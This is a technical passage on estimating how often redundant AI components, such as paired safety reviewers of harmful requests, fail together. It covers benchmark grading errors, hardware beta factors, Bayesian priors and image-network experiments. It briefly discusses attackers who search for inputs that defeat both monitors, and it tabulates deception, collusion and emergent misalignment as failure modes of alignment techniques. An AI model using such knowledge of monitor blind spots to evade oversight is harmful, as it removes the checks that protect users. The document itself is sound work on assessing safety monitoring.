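*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts checked answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong, sorts those answers into three kinds. Only a model error, where the question and reference answer are sound and the model is wrong, is a failure of the component. In a grader error, the model is right but the grading program rejects its answer, often because it is in a different but equivalent mathematical form. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective.

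Benchmark errors especially distort estimates of rho, because every component is scored against the same reference answers. Suppose two components fail independently with p = 0.02, and the reference answer is wrong for 2 per cent of the demands, so that neither component can match it. In a test of 10,000 demands, both components are marked wrong on the 200 demands with faulty answers. On the other 9,800, each fails about 196 times and they fail together about four times. Each component therefore has a measured failure probability of about 4 per cent, and the two share about 204 failures. The estimated coefficient is about 0.49, although the true value is zero.

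If e is the fraction of faulty reference answers, two independent components will appear to have

rho = e(1 − p) / (e + (1 − e) × p).

If half a per cent of the answers in the test set are faulty, independent components that each fail on 2 per cent of demands (p = 0.02) will appear to have a rho of 0.20. The problem gets worse as the components improve, because genuine failures become rarer while the faulty answers remain. With 2 per cent of faulty answers and components that fail on only 0.2 per cent of demands, the apparent rho is 0.91. A faulty answer has the same effect as the shared cause in the beta-factor model, so it also sets a false minimum for the all-fail probability. With 2 per cent of faulty answers, even ten independent components would appear to fail together on 2 per cent of demands.

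Wrong labels are less of a problem for researchers who compare models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can predict and control how much time and memory their code needs, points out that a wrong label affects every model, so it lowers all the scores together and largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. In a simulation that corrupted 15 per cent of the labels, treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the noise in these differences by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still be a poor source of correlations, because the label errors that cancel in a ranking also create false shared failures.

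Grading errors that affect each component independently lower the estimated correlation. If a grader wrongly fails a random 2 per cent of each component's correct answers, a true rho of 0.5 at p = 0.02 will be estimated as about 0.25. The assessor therefore cannot assume that grading errors always make a system look more dangerous than it is.

Both kinds of error are hard to avoid. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that tasks by domain experts often contain unstated assumptions and brittle grading rules that human annotators cannot reliably catch. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older benchmarks reappear in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many generated variants of one question. An analyst who counts the variants separately will record one mistake as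 many shared failures.

### Reading the shared failures

The best protection against errors in the test set is to have someone read every demand on which both components failed, or a random sample if there are too many, and work out the right answer before looking at the reference answer. Automated checks can narrow the search. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) had a GPT model re-answer the questions that both of its models got wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to see whether it agreed with the reference answers. This check can cast doubt on a correct reference answer if the GPT model makes the same mistake as the other two. OpenAI's 2026 audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro used a fuller record, including the models' attempts and traces of how they failed, to flag likely flaws in the evaluation.

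An assessor who checks only the shared failures can miss failures that were graded as successes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that format checkers and older automatic judges can mark a response correct because it satisfies a surface rule. If both reviewers benefit from the same lenient rule, a real joint failure appears in the table as a joint success. The assessor should therefore also read a sample from the other three cells of the table. The assessor should either remove any defective demand from the record for all the components, or correct its reference answer and regrade them all.

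Reading the programs also reveals causes of failure that the counts don't show. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of their problems. For one problem, which was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values lay. Programs like these can have a low coefficient on one set of inputs and a much higher one on another that triggers the flaw every time.

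### Chen's 17 questions

Grading errors had a large enough effect to overturn a published finding. In June 2026 Chen reported results for 67 language models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models had apparently missed the same 17 of 330 questions, which put the all-fail probability at 5.2 per cent. This was higher than a Gaussian model fitted to the pairwise correlations could explain, and it looked like a shared blind spot.

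Chen has since withdrawn the figure. According to the September 2026 update of the project's web summary, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), an audit traced 16 of the 17 questions to grading defects and the other to an answer that had been cut off. The reference answers included "x=5" and "864 inches²", which no response could match under the grading rules. After the correction, each of the 330 questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

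The defects would also have distorted the pairwise coefficients. The best model in the corrected results was right on 98.8 per cent of the questions, so it missed about four. Suppose two models each missed four questions, with none in common. Their true coefficient would be −0.01. If the 16 defective questions were also marked wrong for both models, each would have 20 failures, 16 of them shared, and the coefficient would be 0.79.

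A confidence interval would not have revealed the grader's error. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 17 out of 330 runs from about 3 to 8 per cent and does not overlap the interval for the corrected count of zero, which has an upper limit of 1.1 per cent. These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled, so testing more questions with the same grader would have produced a narrower interval around the wrong value.

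Chen's other results changed for similar reasons. In an experiment in the first release, models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark without the multiple-choice options. Chen reported that all the models got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong, but most of those 10 could not be answered without their options. Chen then screened the questions, using criteria fixed before collecting new data, and 54 remained. When a panel of five language models judged the answers by majority vote, at least one model answered each of the 54 correctly. When an answer counted as correct only if all five judges agreed that it was, every model still appeared to fail the same four questions. Each pair of judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.92, but whether any joint failures appeared still depended on the voting rule.

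On competition programming problems, the joint failures also disappeared once the grader accepted every valid output. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one joint failure remained among 124 questions. Every model that had to answer directly got that question wrong, but even raters who had not seen the models' results, human or not, considered it ambiguous.

The models may still share blind spots, since the corrected count is consistent with an all-fail probability of up to 1.1 per cent. Most of their genuine failures on these benchmarks may also differ from the failures that matter in a working system. As the update notes, a cluster of joint failures shows that the models have something in common, but identifying it requires reading the questions.

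### Rare, shifted and hostile inputs

Even with perfect grading, a coefficient measured on ordinary inputs can be too low for the inputs that cause the most joint failures. Suppose 99 per cent of harmful requests arrive in normal conditions, when each of two reviewers independently fails on 0.5 per cent of them. The other 1 per cent arrive during outages, when the monitoring data is unreliable and each reviewer fails on 40 per cent of requests, with rho = 0.6. Testing only normal requests would give a rho of zero and a predicted joint failure rate of 0.0025 per cent. Over the full mix, rho is 0.34 and the joint failure rate is 0.31 per cent, more than a hundred times as high.

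A random sample of the full mix would give the right answer on average, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten outage requests, and nearly all the shared failures would come from those ten. The company can get a more precise estimate by deliberately testing more outage requests, for example 1,000 of them and 9,000 normal ones. It then calculates the failure probabilities and the joint failure probability for each group, combines them using the true weights of 1 and 99 per cent, and calculates rho from the combined probabilities. Averaging the two groups' coefficients with those weights would give 0.006 instead of 0.34, because it ignores the difference in difficulty between the groups.

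The company can also use the separate figures to calculate the effect of a change in conditions. If outages become more common and 5 per cent of harmful requests arrive during them, rho rises to 0.61 and both reviewers fail on 1.5 per cent of requests, even though neither reviewer has changed. For each stratum, the assessor should report the joint failure probability along with rho, because rho can be near zero for uniformly hard requests.

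This approach works only for conditions that the company has tested. A new type of database might produce requests unlike any in the record, and reweighting old results can't show how the reviewers will handle them.

The risk from hostile inputs is even harder to estimate, because the attacker chooses the inputs. A wording that defeats both reviewers might occur once in a million ordinary requests and have no visible effect on the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Attackers also search for such wordings, and researchers have found with image classifiers that an input that fools one model often fools others. A coefficient from ordinary traffic cannot measure this risk, so the company needs testers who try to defeat both reviewers at once, and it should record how often they succeed and how many attempts they need.

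## Setting a value when shared failures are too few to count

Two reviewers that never failed together in a test of 1,000 harmful requests could still have a coefficient of up to about 0.29, and the company may have no more requests to test them on. The assessor then needs a value from another source, or an argument that the decision doesn't depend on the exact value.

### Values from hardware checklists

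Engineers often give a system a beta factor without having seen any of its components fail together. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures due to causes that fail the whole group. The IEC 61508 standard has a scoring procedure for choosing it, set out in a December 1997 text of Part 6 (IEC, 1997). The assessor goes through a checklist of defences against common-cause failure and adds up the points for those the system has. The checklist covers physical separation, diversity, simple and proven design, analysis of past failures, maintenance procedures, training, control of the surroundings and environmental testing.

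For the electronics that make the decision, separate cabinets earn 3 points. Using electronics in one channel and relays in another earns 7, and training the designers to understand common-cause failures earns 5. Designers who never communicated with each other earn only 2, while testing the system against heat, vibration and similar stresses earns 20. The total determines the beta factor:

| Total score | Beta factor for decision electronics | Beta factor for sensors and actuators |
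|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

In a worked example, two channels of different design score 59, which gives a beta factor of 2 per cent. Two channels of similar design score 44.5, just under the threshold for 2 per cent, so their beta factor is 5 per cent. IEC allows a lower value for failures that the system's own tests can detect, because a shared cause seldom stops every channel at once. If a shared cooling fan fails, one channel may overheat tens of minutes before the next, and a test that runs every minute can shut the system down safely before the next one overheats. With thorough tests such as this, the score for the diverse channels rises to 126 and their beta factor for detectable failures falls to 0.5 per cent.

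IEC acknowledges that these values rest on engineering judgement rather than measurement, because it knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures that could calibrate the tables. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (2024), Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat examined the 37 questions in the 2010 edition and found no explanation of how each question's points were chosen.

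Field data suggest that borrowed values can be much too low even for hardware. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. The records varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause failures in a type of equipment that often failed together elsewhere. They also point out that the scoring bands are so wide that an improvement such as better separation often leaves the beta factor unchanged.

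Groups of more than two channels need a further adjustment, and the evidence for it is even weaker. IGEM, the UK's Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, multiplies the two-channel beta factor by 0.4 if any one of three channels is enough, and by 2 if two of the three must work. It describes such multipliers as conjecture, with no empirical data to support them.

There are stronger reasons not to use these values for AI components. IEC restricts the procedure to hardware, considers modelling software failures this way impracticable, and warns against using the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. The restriction to hardware remains in the current edition (IEC, 2010) and in a draft of the next one (IEC, 2025).

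The scoring also gives points for the wrong defences. Two reviewers would get 20 points if their servers had passed heat and vibration tests, which have no bearing on whether the reviewers misread a policy. They would get no points for having different training data or separate evidence. The allowance for self-tests doesn't apply either, because it depends on a delay between failures, and two models that misread the same request both get it wrong the first time they see it.

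The highest beta factor in the table, 10 per cent, can be far too low. For two reviewers that each fail on 1 per cent of harmful requests, it gives a joint failure probability of about 0.0011. If the reviewers were instances of one model, with the coefficient of 0.916 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, the probability would be 0.0092, more than eight times as high. Someone assessing an AI system could still use a similar checklist, with questions about suppliers, training data, prompts and evidence. But nobody could justify the points given for each defence without records of how often components with that defence failed together.

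### Event records and alpha factors

The nuclear industry has collected records of this kind. Hauge and colleagues describe the International Common Cause Data Exchange, which began in 1994 and gathers reports of common-cause events from nuclear plants in nine countries. Analysts can use event records to estimate alpha factors, which give more detail than a beta factor. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) defines an alpha factor as the fraction of failure events in which a particular number of components failed.

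Suppose a record for groups of three pumps contains 100 failure events. One pump failed in 90 of them, two failed in 8, and all three failed in 2. The alpha factors are then 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. To get the probability that all k components fail, the analyst combines these with a single component's failure probability, p:

all-fail probability = p × k × alpha_k / (alpha_1 + 2 × alpha_2 + … + k × alpha_k).

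The denominator is the average number of components that fail per event, here 1.12. If each pump fails on 1 per cent of demands, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.06 / 1.12, or about 0.0005. The method is useful because p and the alpha factors can come from different data. Engineers usually have many records of single failures and few of joint failures, so they can estimate p from the larger set. Alpha factors also distinguish double failures from triple ones, which pairwise coefficients cannot do.

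The nuclear model requires some care when applied to AI components. It treats failures as occurring at moments in continuous time, where independent failures never coincide, so every double failure counts as a sign of dependence. AI components, however, can fail on the same demand by chance. If three independent reviewers each fail on 10 per cent of requests, two or more will fail on about a tenth of the requests where at least one fails, even without a shared cause.

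Assessors of AI systems also have less data. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard tools for building fault trees take failure probabilities from data sheets, which language-model agents do not have. Benchmark records such as Stanford's SuperGPQA page show which models failed on the same questions, but only for examinations. A record comparable to the nuclear one would have to cover systems in use and list every component that received a demand, including those that handled it correctly. It would also go out of date faster, because developers replace models much sooner than power stations replace valves.

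### Expert analysis of shared weaknesses

Experts can judge whether components share a weakness even if nobody has seen them fail. Dung and Mai do this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system behave safely. They ask whether each technique is prone to each of seven failure modes, which are conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

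Three of the techniques train a model on feedback about its outputs, given by people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by another AI in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and by a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

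| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
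| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode. High cost is a failure mode because developers may refuse to use a technique that makes their systems less capable. The capability column covers both very advanced systems and sudden jumps in capability. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. "Hard to judge" means checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. "Bad generalisation" means what a model learns in safety training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

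RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three together is risky. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, which makes them a more promising pair if developers can combine them. Six of the seven techniques are prone to bad generalisation, so any combination of those six keeps that weakness.

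A coefficient calculated from the table depends on which failure modes are listed. Treating the seven failure modes as seven demands gives a correlation of 0.4 between the rows for RLHF and representation engineering. Adding seven more that affect neither technique would raise it to 0.55, although the techniques would be no more alike. The calculation also gives every failure mode the same weight, even though a single probable one could cause more joint failures than five improbable ones.

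To get a coefficient, the assessor would need to know how often each condition occurs and how likely each component is to fail under it. For example, if the company's two reviewers read the same monitoring feed, rho depends on how often the feed is stale, but a table of shared weaknesses would have the same entry whether that happened often or rarely.

The table does support a rough ordering. For example, RLAIF is probably a worse backup for RLHF than representation engineering is. Even this assumes that the failure modes matter about equally. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their text does not always match their table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. An assessor can use this kind of analysis to choose which reviewers to combine and which conditions to test most heavily, but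 can't get the number for the formula from it.

### A prior updated by test data

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine a judgement of this kind with a small number of results. Troffaes and colleagues show how for alpha factors. In their example, a group of four components had 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Dividing the counts by 36 gives an estimate of zero for triple and quadruple failures, which is unreasonable after so few events.

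The assessor therefore starts with a prior estimate for each alpha factor and updates it:

updated estimate = (number of events of this kind + s × prior estimate) / (total events + s).

The learning parameter, s, determines how much weight the prior gets. With s = 10, the prior counts for as much as ten observed events. Troffaes and colleagues use a range of values because no single one suits every kind of event. A small s works well for events that have occurred often, but it pulls the estimates for events that have never occurred too quickly towards zero. The top of their range is 10, the number of single failures in a row that would persuade them to halve their highest estimate for multiple failures. The bottom is 1, because one multiple failure at the start would be enough for them to halve their lowest estimate for single failures. The table gives the lowest and highest results:

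| Components that failed | Events | Prior estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 0.950 | 0.967 to 0.972 |
| Two | 1 | 0.030 | 0.0278 to 0.0283 |
| Three | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0004 to 0.0033 |
| Four | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.0011 |

The estimate for double failures hardly depends on s, partly because the prior was already close to the observed share. For quadruple failures, the highest estimate is eight times the lowest. The choice of prior matters even more. With s = 4, a prior that gives all four kinds of event the same probability puts the share of quadruple failures at 0.025, more than twenty times the highest value in the table. Troffaes and colleagues call this degree of variation "somewhat alarming", which is why they work with a set of priors. Letting s vary also helps the assessor see when the data contradict the prior, because the range of results then widens.

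The company can use the same method for its two reviewers. In the test of 1,000 requests, each reviewer failed ten times and they never failed together, for a total of 20 failure events. Suppose the assessor thinks that up to half of failure events might involve both reviewers, and sets s at 10. The updated share is (0 + 5) / 30, or 0.17, which gives a joint failure probability of about 0.003 at p = 0.01. An assessor who started from a hardware-like share of 5 per cent would get a joint failure probability of about 0.0003 from the same test.

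The ninefold difference comes entirely from the prior. More test results would narrow it, but 20 failure events are too few. A prior for AI components should therefore be based on measurements of similar models on similar tasks, and the assessor should report the result for the most pessimistic prior those measurements allow.

### Varying the uncertain values

An assessor can try several values instead of settling on one, and see how much the result changes. Tunctürk and colleagues did this for a system that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the hazard statements from the images. The researchers made this last stage redundant by having three models read the same page and keeping each statement that at least two reported.

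They ran each model ten times on saved pages for each of nine substances, making 270 calls in total. Three calls failed for technical reasons and did not count. An answer was correct only if it contained exactly the hazard statements on the official record. The models failed only on the seven substances with several statements; the other two had one each. The estimates below assume that substances with several statements make up 80 per cent of demands.

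| System | Failed runs, substances with several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

Each range, which Tunctürk and colleagues call an envelope, shows how the estimate changes with the choice of prior. It doesn't include sampling error, so the true uncertainty is greater.

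The vote was much more reliable than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one. GPT-5-mini almost never failed, but Gemini and Qwen could outvote it if they both failed on the same substance. GPT-5-mini would have to fail on about 8 per cent of substances with several statements before the vote did better on them, assuming that failures were independent and that Gemini and Qwen failed at their observed rates for those substances. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a redundant system with its best component, because a company that decided against redundancy could use that component alone.

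They then varied the fraction of the best agent's failures that comes from a cause shared by all three agents. Raising this fraction from 0 to 1 changed the vote's range only from 0.0357–0.0620 to 0.0359–0.0723. This small change doesn't show that correlation is unimportant, because in their model a shared cause always makes all three agents fail, so it can't occur more often than the best agent fails, which is very rarely.

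The analysis therefore leaves out causes that affect only Gemini and Qwen, and these matter most for the vote. If GPT-5-mini never fails, the vote fails exactly when the other two fail together. At their observed failure rates, they would fail together on 4.3 per cent of the substances with several statements if their failures were independent. The figure could be as low as zero, or as high as 10.1 per cent if Qwen failed whenever Gemini did. Over all demands, the vote's failure probability would rise from zero to 0.081 as the coefficient for this pair rose from −0.29 to its maximum of 0.39. This range is far wider than the one Tunctürk and colleagues found by varying the shared cause.

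The reliability of the voter, the program that combines the answers, had a large effect. If the voter fails with probability v and the models would lose the vote with probability m, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m.

This can't fall below v, no matter how many models the company adds. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed v = 0.001 in their main estimate. At v = 0.05, the range for the vote rose to 0.083–0.108, about the same as for Gemini alone. At v = 0.10, it rose to 0.131–0.155.

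The one vote that failed in the test did so after a technical error removed Gemini's answer. The combining rule then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The researchers' model does not include this fallback, but it generally overestimates failures because it counts a vote as failed whenever two models are wrong, even if they leave out different statements and the vote would still restore both.

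The sample is too small to determine how strongly the models' failures are correlated. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that the two models complement each other, because all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others. If each model's failing substances were chosen at random, the two would have none in common with probability 4/7. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once instead of ten times, the range became 0.004–0.335 for the best model and 0.048–0.407 for the vote, so it was unclear which was better.

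The test also gave every model the correct page. In use, the agent that searches for the page could return the wrong one, and all three models would then report the hazards of a different substance. If this happened on 2 per cent of demands, the probability of failure would be at least about 0.02 for the vote and for each model alone, whatever the correlation between the models.

### Finding the break-even value

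An assessor can use a sensitivity analysis to make a decision by calculating the value of rho at which redundancy stops being worthwhile, then checking whether the evidence rules it out. This is often easier than estimating rho.

If three reviewers each fail on 10 per cent of harmful requests and every pair has the same coefficient, rho, a majority vote with a reliable voter is always better than a single reviewer when rho is below 0.26. Above 0.26 it may be worse, depending on how often all three fail together. Failures of the voter can also cancel the benefit. At rho = 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives a failure probability of 0.073 for the vote, and a voter that failed on 3 per cent of requests would raise this to 0.10, which is no better than one reviewer.

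When one rejection is enough to block a request, the choice of rho depends on what the company wants from the second reviewer. Suppose it already has reviewer A and is considering B. One deletion request in 1,000 is harmful, a wrong deletion costs £50,000, and B costs £0.20 per request, including the delays when it blocks legitimate deletions. B prevents a loss only when A fails and B does not, which happens on a fraction (1 − rho) × p(1 − p) of harmful requests. At p = 0.01, B saves an average of £0.495 × (1 − rho) per request and breaks even at rho = 0.60. The test of 1,000 requests was consistent with values of rho up to about 0.29, so B is worth buying.

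That calculation treats p as known, although the company estimated it from only ten failures. Directly counting the harmful requests that A missed and B caught avoids this problem. B caught all ten that A missed, or 1 per cent of the requests in the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fraction starts at 0.48 per cent, which is above the 0.4 per cent at which B pays for itself.

Now suppose the company has promised its customers that no more than one harmful request in 1,000 will get through. With two reviewers at p = 0.01, this requires rho to be no higher than 0.09, and the test does not rule out higher values. The company would need about 3,000 requests without a joint failure to support the promise with 95 per cent confidence. Even if rho were 0.05, low enough to keep the promise, the reviewers would have only about a one in six chance of getting through 3,000 requests without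 failing together.

The same test can justify buying the second reviewer, because it contained ten failures that B caught. It can't justify the promise, which depends on how often both reviewers fail on the same request, because it contained no shared failures. Until the company has more evidence, it can use both reviewers but should promise only that no more than three harmful requests in 1,000 will get through, which is the limit the test supports.

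## Values measured for image classifiers and perception networks

Much of the early evidence on rho for neural networks comes from image recognition, where networks fail often enough for researchers to count shared failures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether a car maker could prove that a perception system is safer than a human driver by giving it several networks and testing each one separately. Their networks were small even for 2021, so the values they measured are not a guide to current systems. But the researchers changed one factor at a time, so they could see which factors affected rho.

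### Two networks for one image

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two sets of small images, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines). The networks in a pair could have the same or different training images, architectures (one had an extra layer), and methods of setting their initial weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

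Only the training images made much difference:

| Data set | Training images | Average accuracy | Rho | Both fail (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | same | 91% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | different | 90% | 0.57 to 0.58 | 6.5% |
| CIFAR10 | same | 72% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 22% |
| CIFAR10 | different | 66% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 26% |

Even when the networks differed in all three respects, rho was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. The last column, calculated with the formula for equal components, shows that the lower coefficients brought no benefit. Networks trained on different images shared a smaller fraction of their failures, but they also failed more often, so the pair was no better on letters and worse on photographs.

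The loss of accuracy is hard to explain. According to the paper, every network received half of the training images to keep the comparison fair. If so, a network's accuracy should not depend on which half its partner received, so the six-point drop on CIFAR10 suggests that the set-ups differed in some other way.

Gottschalk and colleagues then checked whether the correlation came from some images being harder than others. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, measured by the entropy of their predicted probabilities. In the most uncertain group, the coefficient for the most diverse pairs fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs, but a statistical test still rejected independence.

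In the groups where the networks were most certain, the coefficient was close to 1. Failures are rare there, but when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. One possible reason is mislabelled images, which would count against both networks. Whatever the cause, this pattern is awkward for a safety system, because a car can slow down when its networks are unsure, but a second network almost never caught the failures that came without that warning.

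### More and less similar models

In a 2025 study of error correlation, Li and colleagues compared several types of model on CIFAR10. Two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with the other models. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were also highly correlated with each other. Language models that the researchers fine-tuned to classify financial news showed more widespread correlation than the image models, which they attributed to the shared transformer architecture. They classed coefficients above 0.7 as strong, but these are phi-K values, not rho. They also trained the image models on only 2,000 pictures and did not try to maximise accuracy.

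The study's three scenarios concern what the models have in common, although it is presented as covering models deployed in parallel or in sequence. In the scenario just described, different models learn from the same data. In another, eight XGBoost models predicted Californian house prices, each without one of the eight input variables. The four that lacked the age of the houses, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households had strongly correlated errors, because the predictions depended mostly on location and income. The researchers calculated Pearson's coefficient from the size of each error in the predicted price, so it isn't rho either. Any part of a price that the variables cannot explain appears in every model's error, and would make even excellent models look correlated.

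The remaining scenario concerns foundation models, large pre-trained models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Li and colleagues adapted several of them to each of four image tasks and found that error rates were correlated across tasks. Models built on VGG networks made fewer errors than those built on ResNet on all four. This is evidence that a weak foundation model raises the error rates of the models built on it, but it doesn't show whether two models fail on the same image, because the tasks used different images.

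Other measurements vary widely. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23 between linear classifiers fitted to the internal activity of different deep vision networks on one data set, about the same as between two monkeys. Kappa understates rho when accuracies differ. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports results for six vision-language models, each run three times on 300 path-following puzzles. Kappa between runs of the same model was between 0.64 and 0.96, and rho should be about the same. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42 to 74 per cent of cases. Running the same model again is therefore a poor form of redundancy for this task.

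### Training networks to fail apart

Since different data and architectures had not produced independence, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train for it. A network normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when it gives the right answer a low probability. They trained two networks together and added a penalty to the loss whenever one of them was wrong:

penalty = −log(1 − probability that the other network gives to the same wrong answer).

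The penalty is about 0.1 if the other network gives the wrong answer a probability of 10 per cent, and 2.3 if it gives it 90 per cent. A weight, λ, sets the penalty's importance relative to the ordinary loss. The penalty discourages identical mistakes but not all joint failures, because the second network can avoid it by giving a different wrong answer.

With a moderate penalty (λ = 7.5), the coefficient on EMNIST fell from about 0.7 to 0.5, and joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent. The paper describes joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy of the pair's pooled answer. The starting figure fits the first description, because the coefficient and accuracy of an ordinary pair imply that both networks fail on 6.5 per cent of images. If that description is the right one, the training removed about one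 in seven joint failures.

With a strong penalty (λ = 200), the coefficient was below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Two networks with that accuracy would both fail on 7.8 per cent of images even if they failed independently, a higher rate than the ordinary pair's.

Training with the penalty reduced the coefficient for the most uncertain eighth of the letters from 0.44 to 0.07, the lowest value for any group of images. It reduced the coefficient for the most uncertain photographs only from 0.33 to 0.21. In the three groups of letters where the networks were most certain, the coefficient remained at 0.99 or higher, so the penalty had the least effect where high uncertainty gave no warning of failure.

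With five networks, the benefit depended on whether the system needed one network to be right or a majority. At λ = 10, at least one network was right on 97 per cent of letters, compared with 96 per cent for five networks trained separately, but the share on which a majority was right fell from 92 to 90 per cent. At λ = 100 the majority figure fell to 64 per cent, because the individual networks' accuracies ranged from 39 to 91 per cent. A different penalty, applied directly to the correlation, produced negative coefficients but improved the results even less.

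### Checking the joint models against five networks

The five separately trained networks can also be used to test the joint models for three or more components. Each network failed on about 9 per cent of letters, and the average pairwise coefficient was 0.67. The table compares the measured results with three models' predictions based on those two numbers.

| Networks that are right | Measured | Beta-binomial | Beta factor | Independent |
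|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one | 96% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| at least two | 94% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| at least three | 92% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| at least four | 90% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| all five | 85% | 85% | 81% | 62% |

The beta-binomial model, in which difficulty varies smoothly across images, is within a percentage point of every measured value. The beta-factor model predicts that all five networks fail on 6 per cent of images, compared with the measured 4 per cent, because it assumes that any cause of a shared failure makes every network fail. These results cover one data set and one kind of network, and the published figures are rounded. The beta-binomial model's good fit is also weak evidence about rarer failures, where a cause that makes every network fail would matter most.

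### Proving a very low failure rate

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly proving a perception system safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would have cost over a trillion euros to label. This was their most favourable case, based on German road deaths in 2019. If the system failed only when two independent networks both failed, each network would have to meet only a modest failure rate, and about 52 million images would be enough. With a failure correlation coefficient of just 0.01 between the networks, the number rises to 37 billion.

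A simpler target shows why. Suppose the system may fail on no more than one image in 100 million. To show this directly with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 300 million images without a failure. If the system has two networks and their failures are independent, each may fail on one image in 10,000, and about 37,000 images per network are enough. When they are correlated, the joint failure probability is roughly rho × p, so each network has to be far more reliable:

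| Rho | Failure rate allowed for each network | Images needed for both networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 7.4 million |
| 0.25 | 1 in 25 million | 184 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 60 million | 443 million |

The last column assumes a separate set of images for each network. When rho is above about 0.4, as it was for every ordinary pair in the 2021 experiments, testing the networks separately takes more images than testing the system directly.

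The table's figures also depend on knowing rho. To use the first row, the tester would have to show that rho is no higher than about 0.0001. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes about 270 million images, all given to both networks. The direct test needs only slightly more, because showing that joint failures are rare enough amounts to showing that the system works.

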